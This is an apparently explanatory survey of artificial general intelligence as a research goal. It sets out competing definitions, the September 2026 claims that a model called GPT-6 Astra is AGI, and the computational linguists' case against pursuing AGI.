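# Artificial general intelligence as a research goal, and the case computational linguists make against it

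## What the goal is and who disputes it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do all or nearly all the thinking tasks that people can do. Researchers disagree about the definition, but several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their stated purpose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in its charter that it will "attempt to directly build" AGI, and Google DeepMind says AGI could help drive "one of the greatest transformations in history". Critics led by computational linguists think this is a bad goal. The best known of them, Emily M. Bender of the University of Washington, argues that people who expect AGI mistake fluent text for understanding. She and her allies also argue that nobody can properly test for general ability, that the goal distorts research, and that pursuing it concentrates money and power in a few firms.

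The dispute was mostly about the future until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took that answer as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term.

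### Language models

Astra is a language model, and most of the argument is about such models. Engineers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, where a piece is a word or part of a word. Given the pieces so far, w₁ to wₜ₋₁, the model computes a probability P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) for every piece in its vocabulary. The training program then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to lower the penalty −log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), which is large when the model gave the actual next piece a low probability. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the data, and training can use a large part of the written internet. To produce text, the program picks a piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

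People disagree about whether predicting text is a narrow skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that the task is special because a model must learn a good deal about the world, as well as grammar, to predict text well. Bender, in *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, describes a language model as a model of how word forms are distributed in text. She grants that this distribution gives clues to which words are similar in meaning, and that it also carries people's biases, but she finds nothing like understanding in it.

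After this first stage, a model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question, so companies train it further on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and more training pushes the language model toward answers that the second model rates highly. Companies have also added training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result or computer programs that must pass a set of tests. The model produces many attempts, a program checks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. These later stages matter to the dispute because the critics' best-known argument, from 2020, concerns systems that learn from text alone. A model that engineers have corrected using people's judgements or the results of running a program has had more than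 text to learn from, though it is hard to say how much this adds.

The last step is to let the model act. An "agent" is a language model run in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as new input, and this repeats until the task is finished. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes Astra working this way across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications. Fried reports OpenAI's claims that Astra can lay out a printed circuit board and draft a tax return from a wage statement, and that it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. These are the company's own examples and give little indication of how often the model fails at such work, but a system that does these things clearly does more than produce plausible text.

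"Scaling" means improving models by using more data, more computing power and larger networks, and it is the main reason the companies spend so much. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors. A "benchmark" is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to compare systems. As a safeguard, researchers normally test on held-out data, which the developers kept away from the system while building it. This gets harder as the training text grows to include much of what is online. Well-known benchmarks include ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs, and SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, complains that researchers have treated ImageNet's size and SuperGLUE's variety as stand-ins for generality.

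### How a thinking machine became an explicit goal

The ambition is as old as the name "artificial intelligence". *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), written by four researchers in August 1955, asked for support for a ten-man, two-month study at Dartmouth College the following summer. They based the study on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, "not lack of machine capacity", whereas scaling relies on nearly the opposite judgement.

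Bender objects that calling the claim a conjecture spared the proposal's authors from defending it or defining its terms. She also regards "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term from the start, one that tied together a diverse set of problems for a funder and set the group apart from neighbouring work on cybernetics. The proposal does contain no argument for the conjecture, but a research proposal may reasonably start from a guess, and the lack of an argument doesn't make the guess false. Engineers later built ChatGPT by specifying a network and a training procedure, and the rest came from data. No one wrote down a precise description of English grammar and common sense and programmed it in, so language models are not much of a test of the Dartmouth conjecture either way, unless one counts the network's billions of numbers as the description.

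After the early promises went unmet, the United States cut back its support following a critical 1966 report on machine translation, and Britain did the same after another critical report in 1973. The field calls such periods "AI winters". *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction by the long-standing AGI researcher Wang (2007), recounts how mainstream AI moved in the 1970s and 1980s from general-purpose systems to special-purpose solutions for specific problems. Wang thinks this left the field with an identity crisis. Bender, telling the same history, points out that research on particular tasks such as speech or image processing continued during the winters, often without the AI label, which suggests that such work doesn't need the goal of general intelligence.

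Goertzel told Musser that anyone who spoke of real thinking machines during the AI winter of the 1990s passed for "a nutcase". The people who wanted to revive the old aim needed a name for it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Goertzel and Pennachin had rejected "strong AI", partly because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak and partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. The book appeared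 in 2005 according to Goertzel, or 2006 according to Wang. A workshop in 2006 drew about 40 people, and the group started its own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009 because the mainstream did not share its outlook.

Legg then took the idea into business, founding DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a talk that August, Hassabis hesitated briefly before saying he meant to build AGI, according to an account republished by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society. DeepMind started with games, and one early program learned to play 49 Atari games from only the screen pixels and an instruction to maximise the score. Google bought the company in 2014 for £400 million. According to a profile in The Times Magazine, DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use that to solve everything else.

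OpenAI adopted AGI as a goal in its charter, which The Next Web covered in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (April 2018). The charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Eight years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, restated the mission in *Our principles* (2026) and gave more space to who will hold power over the technology. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interpreted this shift as less AGI and more politics.

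By then many people were using the word very differently from those who had popularised it. Wang observes that many now treat AGI and large language models as the same thing, though his own community has pursued quite different designs, including systems built on logic and models of human cognition. The critics' argument that language models cannot understand anything, even if it is sound, therefore does not apply to those other designs, while an argument that nobody should be aiming at AGI applies to all of them.

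### The critics and their field

Computational linguistics is the study of language with computational methods and the building of systems that process it. In *ACL Is Not an AI Conference*, Bender (2024) lists typical questions in the field, such as how languages differ, how to build technology for transcription or translation, and how to evaluate that technology. She was speaking as president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society. The engineering side is usually called natural language processing (NLP), and not everyone agrees that it is part of computational linguistics.

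Computational linguists encountered the new models before almost anyone else. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, and in 2018 Google released BERT, a Transformer model that researchers could adapt to many language tasks. Bender recalls that claims of "understanding" began to appear repeatedly from then on, and that she spent a great deal of time arguing about them on Twitter. About four years later, ChatGPT brought the same claims to the general public. It also made whole types of NLP research look pointless within days, and Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, write of many researchers in "an existential crisis". The timing explains why linguists were early critics, but it doesn't make them right. One could suspect that people whose specialism had just lost ground were somewhat reluctant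 to be impressed, though Bender's objections came well before ChatGPT.

Bender trained in syntax and sociolinguistics and spent years building computer-readable grammars by hand, work that most machine-learning research has little use for. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller, also a computational linguist, published a paper on meaning whose central thought experiment is about an octopus tapping an undersea cable. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published the next year, is about the risks of ever larger language models. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Bender's co-authors included Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Margaret Mitchell, a computational linguist and former student of Bender's, who together led Google's Ethical AI team. The paper became famous because of a dispute with Google, which had approved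 it and then told its employees to take their names off. Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender, reports that Gebru lost her job in December 2020 and Mitchell lost hers two months later, and that both regard this as retaliation.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, joined Bender in a podcast that criticizes exaggerated claims about AI, and the two published a book, *The AI Con*, in 2025. Hanna worries mostly about AI's effect on work. On the book's website, she describes employers who lay off full-time staff because of promises made about AI tools, then hire them back for less pay. She dismisses the idea of a masterful AI taking over the world.

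Many computational linguists disagree with this group. Christopher Manning of Stanford University told Weil that tying meaning to things outside language is a "narrow position", and he thinks the contexts in which a word appears can supply much of its meaning. He also does not want to slow the technology down. Weil notes that he is a partner in a venture fund that invests in AI, and that Bender has no such stake. Goldberg (2024), in *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)*, agreed with the title of Bender's address and with the research practices she recommended, but accused her of attacking a straw man. In his view, the "AI" in her slides, with its talk of an inevitable singularity, is a belief system held by some companies and individuals, and academic AI researchers are mostly not concerned with it. He also thought she defined the scope of language too narrowly, because people reason in language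 and a language researcher who studies reasoning is therefore still studying language. A reply from another computational linguist, ChangeLing Lab's *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?*, rejected Bender's disciplinary boundaries but agreed that "AI" is a marketing term.

The camps overlap. In July 2026 Philip Resnik told the ACL's annual meeting that the field was suffering a "success catastrophe". Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* (2026) records his argument that the field had lost its variety of methods and much of its interest in language as such because of the commercial success of language models. That is close to Bender's complaint about research, but Resnik also accepts that these models are now inseparable from the field's work.

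### Three questions

Whether AGI is possible, whether it already exists, and whether it is worth pursuing are separate questions, but people often confuse them and treat an argument about one as an argument about another. In setting out the basic questions of AGI research, Wang likewise separates whether anyone can build it from whether anyone should.

Goertzel's opinion of Astra shows that whether AGI is possible, whether it exists yet and whether it is worth pursuing are different questions. He has worked toward AGI for more than two decades, so he evidently thinks it both possible and worth the effort. But after using Astra, he told Musser that it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do on his own. In his view, AGI is not here yet. Agüera y Arcas disagrees, having announced with Peter Norvig in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Anyone who thinks AGI exists must also think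 it possible, but a later model that convinced Goertzel it had arrived would not settle whether it is worth pursuing. A machine with a creative spark could still be a poor target for a whole research field, or dangerous for a few companies to own. Even if a proof that AGI is impossible settled whether it exists, someone could still defend the goal for what researchers find along the way.

Bender criticizes the Dartmouth proposal for assuming without support that intelligence is computable, but this is a weaker claim than saying that AGI is impossible. She considers it obvious that language models do not understand, which is her reason for doubting that AGI has arrived. Her objection to AGI as a goal depends on neither view. Debating Manning at a conference in 2022, she said that too much effort was going into autonomous machines and too little into "useful tools for humans".

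## What "artificial general intelligence" is taken to mean

Definitions of AGI vary in how many kinds of task a machine must handle and how well it must do them. Agüera y Arcas pointed out to Musser that the two are independent. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost any request. The early AGI researchers cared mostly about breadth. They expected machines to overtake people eventually, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Many people now use "AGI" for a machine that is both broad and far better than people, which is closer to what researchers call superintelligence.

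GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case for the definitions because two prominent executives called it AGI within days of its release on 3 September 2026, and outside testers published detailed results.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A machine could meet this definition without understanding anything, because the definition requires only autonomy and performance at work.

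The word "most" is ambiguous because it could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and the charter does not exclude physical work. If nursing, cooking and building make up enough of the total, Astra doesn't meet the standard, because it can operate a computer but has no body. If only work at a computer counts, OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, is a fairly close test. Experienced professionals compare the model's output on tasks from 44 occupations with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. But OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article about the model's test scores, so the launch results don't show whether Astra meets the standard in the company's charter. Even a good result would have left much untested, because GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions, while in most jobs somebody first has to notice what needs doing.

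Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the standard itself. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the charter ranks productivity above care or ethical judgement. One could add that the price of a job tends to fall when machines do it cheaply, so the work that AI masters may stop being especially valuable.

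OpenAI also uses a looser definition, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) cites this definition when reporting the claim by Brockman, the company's president. Johnson responded by asking which humans, smarter at what, and using what tools. Averages over many tests don't settle the matter. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares two of them. Epoch AI, a research group, combined more than 50 benchmarks and ranked Astra above 267 other models. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave it 61 points, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

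### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they described it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

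Here π is the agent, a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and numerical rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could run, with rewards scaled so that no total exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in one environment. K(μ) is that environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The result, Υ, is a number between 0 and 1. A program that plays perfect chess and fails at everything else scores close to zero, because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many.

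Nobody can calculate Υ exactly for Astra or for anything else, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Bennett (2025) notes in a survey of the field, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, that working approximations exist. An approximate score would still not settle whether Astra is AGI, because the formula gives a degree of intelligence and contains no threshold. Setting one at the human level would require a person's score for comparison.

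Bennett also reports a more basic problem, which is that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, or in effect on the programming language. For any two suitable machines, the shortest programs differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, and mathematicians can ignore such a constant in much of the theory. But in this formula the constant is in an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. The right choice of machine can make any agent optimal under the formula.

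Bennett concludes that intelligence cannot be a property of software alone. He writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever runs it and turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment that determines whether the behaviour succeeds. Changing f₂ can change the outcome even if f₁ stays the same. He defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system must plan useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance exploring against using what it already knows. He also takes into account how much data and energy the system needs.

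### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his measure for each task is:

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

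The measure averages this ratio over a range of tasks. The numerator is large when a task differs greatly from anything the system has practised. A person who picks up a card game in ten minutes therefore scores far higher than a program that plays equally well after a million games. Chollet's formal version uses the same notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can compute it exactly either, but he also designed puzzles to test for the ability it describes.

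ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs those tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The model must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results for Astra, each from a different "harness", the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which kept only the notes Astra chose to write down, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. As the testers increased the reasoning effort from medium to maximum, Astra's score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% with the standard harness and stayed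 above 98% with the other.

The headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) goes too far in crediting the higher score to the surrounding software. According to ARC Prize, the second harness adds memory but no knowledge of the games. A person who had to play from notes, having forgotten the thinking behind them, would also do worse. Bennett's formula fits the case well, with the same f₁ and a different f₂. Even the lower score was far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for AGI earlier.

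Astra thus did very well on the test connected with this definition, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Whether it meets the definition is less clear. The action count measures efficiency within the games but leaves out the enormous amount of text Astra learned from beforehand, which belongs under "experience" in Chollet's fraction. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have. "Any skill" is also much broader than a set of games. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and later results suggest it was right to be careful. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a team called Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. Nobody has suggested that this entry, which was built for a contest, is AGI, yet it scored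 higher than Astra did with its standard harness, although the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

### Comparison with people, ability by ability

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed replacing the single threshold with a grid. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems by performance and generality, where a "general" system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It rated the systems of the time as follows:

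| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
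| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues thought that level 2 in the general column came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Astra is clearly past level 1. Placing it at level 2 or above would require its percentile among skilled adults on a broad, agreed set of tasks, which the grid did not include. The published indices rank models only against each other. Astra probably outperforms the median professional at many kinds of computer work, but the grid does not allow a much more precise estimate.

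Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to supply the missing tasks in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing long-term memories.

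That zero matters for Astra because the definition requires 100%, and a model with perfect marks everywhere else would still stop at 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against hiding the gap by keeping a very long record of the current session and treating it as memory. The harness that raised Astra's score did something similar by preserving its reasoning during a game, which is no evidence that Astra could remember a colleague's preferences next month, as an employee would. Unless OpenAI has solved this problem, Astra does not meet the definition, even if it would get close to full marks for reasoning.

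Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, takes a similar view but doesn't use scores. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. One such failure would rule Astra out under any definition of artificial general intelligence that requires every human cognitive ability.

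### The declarations of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, treated Astra's ability to use a computer as the start of the AGI era, rather than relying on any of these tests alone, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. His reasoning was presumably that a machine that can operate any program can at least attempt most office work. Brockman also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single big moment. News reports disagree about how far the company agreed with him. Franzen wrote that OpenAI considered Astra probably the start of AGI, while Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that the company was not officially calling the model AGI.

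Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, posted on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He had said much the same in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. On a call with investors in late August, he called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* suggests that his motive is to sell chips. A commercial interest doesn't make a claim false, but "AGI for certain tasks" is hard to make sense of because AGI is meant to be general.

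Sam Altman, Brockman's chief executive, had recently described AGI on a podcast as "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He felt vindicated by ARC Prize's finding that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact symbolic form, since he had argued for years that AI needs such models of the world. But he denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected Astra to do best where a program can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

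A month later, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores relied on heavily optimised prompts. That criticism has some force against scores a company produces itself, but less against ARC Prize's 62.7%.

### The view that AGI already exists

Some academics had reached Brockman's conclusion long before Astra, and had less commercial interest in it. Agüera y Arcas works for Google, but his co-author Peter Norvig is best known for a standard AI textbook. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), they compared the language models of that year to ENIAC, an electronic computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, and later computers surpassed it in every respect, but it was already general-purpose. Their evidence was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them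 to do, across many topics, tasks and languages. Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser notes that people are different, because some patients with brain damage lose their language and can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas accepts this and replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

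Four researchers at the University of California, San Diego made a fuller case in a *Nature* comment in February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues). They start from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. But no individual can do all of them, and Marie Curie, for example, was not an expert in number theory. On their account, general intelligence therefore requires breadth and enough depth within it, but not perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability. Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they do and say, and that the models of early 2026 already qualified by that standard. The models could pass for human in a Turing test and solve mathematics problems at the level of an olympiad gold medallist. Revolutionary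 discoveries would be even stronger evidence, but almost no human has made one.

Chen and colleagues spend much of the comment answering objections. They argue that language models do have a model of the world, because having one means being able to predict what would happen if things were different, and language models can tell you what happens if you drop a glass, or a pillow, on a tiled floor. They answer the objection that language models lack bodies by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech. They accept that models learn inefficiently but hold that how a model acquired an ability doesn't matter once it has it, which contradicts Chollet. They don't think false statements disqualify a model, because people have false memories and biases too. They also don't think a model needs goals of its own, since an oracle that only answered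 questions could still be intelligent.

Chen and colleagues' best point is that requiring full marks on every ability seems too strict as a definition of intelligence. Henry Molaison, a patient who could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events after brain surgery in 1953, would have scored close to zero on one of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. His results on intelligence tests remained normal, though, and it would be strange to say that he lacked general intelligence. But Molaison also needed care for the rest of his life and could not have held an ordinary job. For someone interested in the economy, his missing ability would be decisive. Chen and colleagues may well be right about the word "intelligence", but that would not show that the machines OpenAI's charter describes exist.

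### Whether AGI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think it is a mistake to look for the moment AGI arrives. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with nuclear weapons. Everyone could see that something had changed after the first nuclear test. With AGI, they argue, no level of capability will have sudden effects on the economy, because effects depend on diffusion. Companies must redesign their work around a new technology, people must learn to use it, and regulators must decide what to allow, all of which takes years or decades. If AGI were defined by its effects, nobody could recognise it until long after its release. On this view, a developer cannot announce AGI under the charter's definition at a product launch, because it cannot observe the system's economic effects in advance.

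Brockman's remarks fit this rather well, because AGI that arrives piecemeal is not much of a milestone. He guessed that people would look back in a couple of years and date AGI to about this time. The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some effects need little diffusion. If a model could do AI research better than its developers, the first company to have it could use it at once, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research would still run into bottlenecks outside the laboratory, such as the need to learn from real use. That is an empirical question, which a definition of AGI would not settle.

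### Whether an undefined goal is a bad goal

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) treat the confusion over definitions as evidence against the whole AGI enterprise. They observe that AGI "famously lacks a precise meaning", and that its definitions mostly suit the financial arrangements of the people who offer them. They mention that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has admitted to having no pithy definition, and that the clearest criterion, $100 billion in profit, came from a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Johnson makes a more careful version of the argument, that nobody can conclude that the model Astra is AGI because no definition is stable enough to measure it against.

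The argument against the goal has three premises. The first is that people do not agree on what AGI is. The second is that without agreement, nobody can tell whether a project is getting closer to AGI or has reached it. The third is that a goal is unsound if nobody can tell this. The first premise is true, as the different definitions' verdicts on Astra show. Astra does superbly on ARC Prize's test, has not been shown to meet the charter's definition, and very likely fails the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, while Chen and colleagues would have counted much weaker models as AGI.

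The usual reply is that sciences often begin without good definitions. Scientists used thermometers for two centuries before Lord Kelvin gave temperature an absolute definition in 1848, and biologists spoke of genes for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. Bennett, following the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, expects the meaning of AGI to become clear in the same way, through long investigation. The comparison is fair up to a point. Early work on temperature was possible because different thermometers mostly agreed on which of two things was hotter, even though nobody could say what they were measuring. Tests of AI also roughly agree when the differences between models are large. Every serious test would put Astra above GPT-4, but Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis disagree about whether Astra is better than the model just before it.

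So the second premise is only half true. People who disagree about where AGI begins can still recognise a large step towards it, and a research group that wants to make systems more general has a usable direction, especially if, like ARC Prize, it states its own definition and publishes results against it. But the lack of agreement does undermine any claim to have reached AGI, and every promise or contract that depends on such a claim. Hanna and Bender therefore have a strong case against OpenAI in particular, which calls AGI its mission, defines it in at least two ways and then lets each user decide whether the company has succeeded. This makes it almost impossible for anyone to show that OpenAI has failed.

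## The case for making it the goal, and the warning that success is dangerous

People who want to build AGI mostly don't wait for an agreed definition. They argue that general systems will outperform specialized ones, that the benefits would be enormous, that an ambitious goal attracts people and money, and that somebody will build AGI anyway. Some of their most determined opponents accept nearly all of these arguments, and want companies to stop trying to build AGI because they too think it is feasible.

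### One general method instead of many special ones

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), made the technical argument in "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay of 2019. He described the same course of events in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers began by building human knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped at first, and later programs that relied on huge amounts of search or learning overtook them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

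- Premise 1: Computation keeps getting cheaper.
- Premise 2: Search and learning keep improving with more computation, whereas hand-built knowledge grows only as fast as people can write it down.
- Conclusion: In the long run, general methods that exploit computation will beat methods that depend on built-in knowledge.

The history fits this well, but the conclusion is about which methods to use, while AGI is a kind of system. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching, which is a general method, but it could not play draughts. Someone could accept everything in the essay and use general methods to build many separate specialized systems. Sutton's argument supports building AGI only if learning also transfers, meaning that what a system learns on one task makes it better at others, so that one system trained on everything does better than many trained separately.

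Among the companies' own statements, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) comes closest to offering evidence for transfer. In 2019, several of the company's future founders worked out "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation. In the version Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the next year, a model's average penalty for errors in predicting the next piece of text is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, so ten times the computation lowers the penalty by about 11%. Because the text covers many subjects, a model with a lower average penalty has usually improved at many things at once.

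The law doesn't predict which abilities will improve, though. Anthropic calls progress a "predictable consequence" of more computation and also says that large models differ from small ones through "sudden, unpredictable changes". Both can be true, because progress is predictable only on average. The founders had once thought that five obstacles might halt progress: multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), logical reasoning, speed of learning, transfer across tasks and long-term memory. By 2023 they gave the first two as examples of obstacles that had been overcome. Long-term memory was still an obstacle two years later, when GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories.

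### The expected benefits

The argument from benefits assumes that a shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding back science, medicine and the economy. AGI would supply intelligence cheaply and in quantity, so it would speed up all three, and the gain would be large enough to justify the cost and the risk. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) give Google DeepMind's version in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. They expect AGI to help with drug discovery, economic growth and climate change, make diagnoses faster and more accurate, and provide personal teaching. They also expect it to let small organisations tackle problems that only large, well-funded institutions could take on before. Altman predicts that what people can do with AI will "dwarf" what they could do with steam engines or electricity.

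OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* goes further and argues that, because the upside is so great, stopping is neither possible nor desirable. A large upside is a reason not to stop, but it has much less to do with whether stopping is possible, except that large rewards tempt others to go ahead.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about what holds medicine back. A machine might design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait for the results. Several of the promised benefits also don't seem to need AGI. Anthropic's early example of AI speeding up biology was AlphaFold, a specialized system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The proponents' best answer is that a general system can work on problems for which nobody has thought to build a specialized one.

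### The record by late 2026

Mathematics is a good test of that answer, because progress there doesn't have to wait for lab experiments or clinical trials. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) recounts a rapid series of results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. In October it released 706 significant results at once.

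The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was solved on 20 November. It concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians define by the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extend to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, every zero of this function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lies on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. It follows that a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most about √x · log x. For a 20-digit x, roughly the first half of the estimate's digits are therefore correct.

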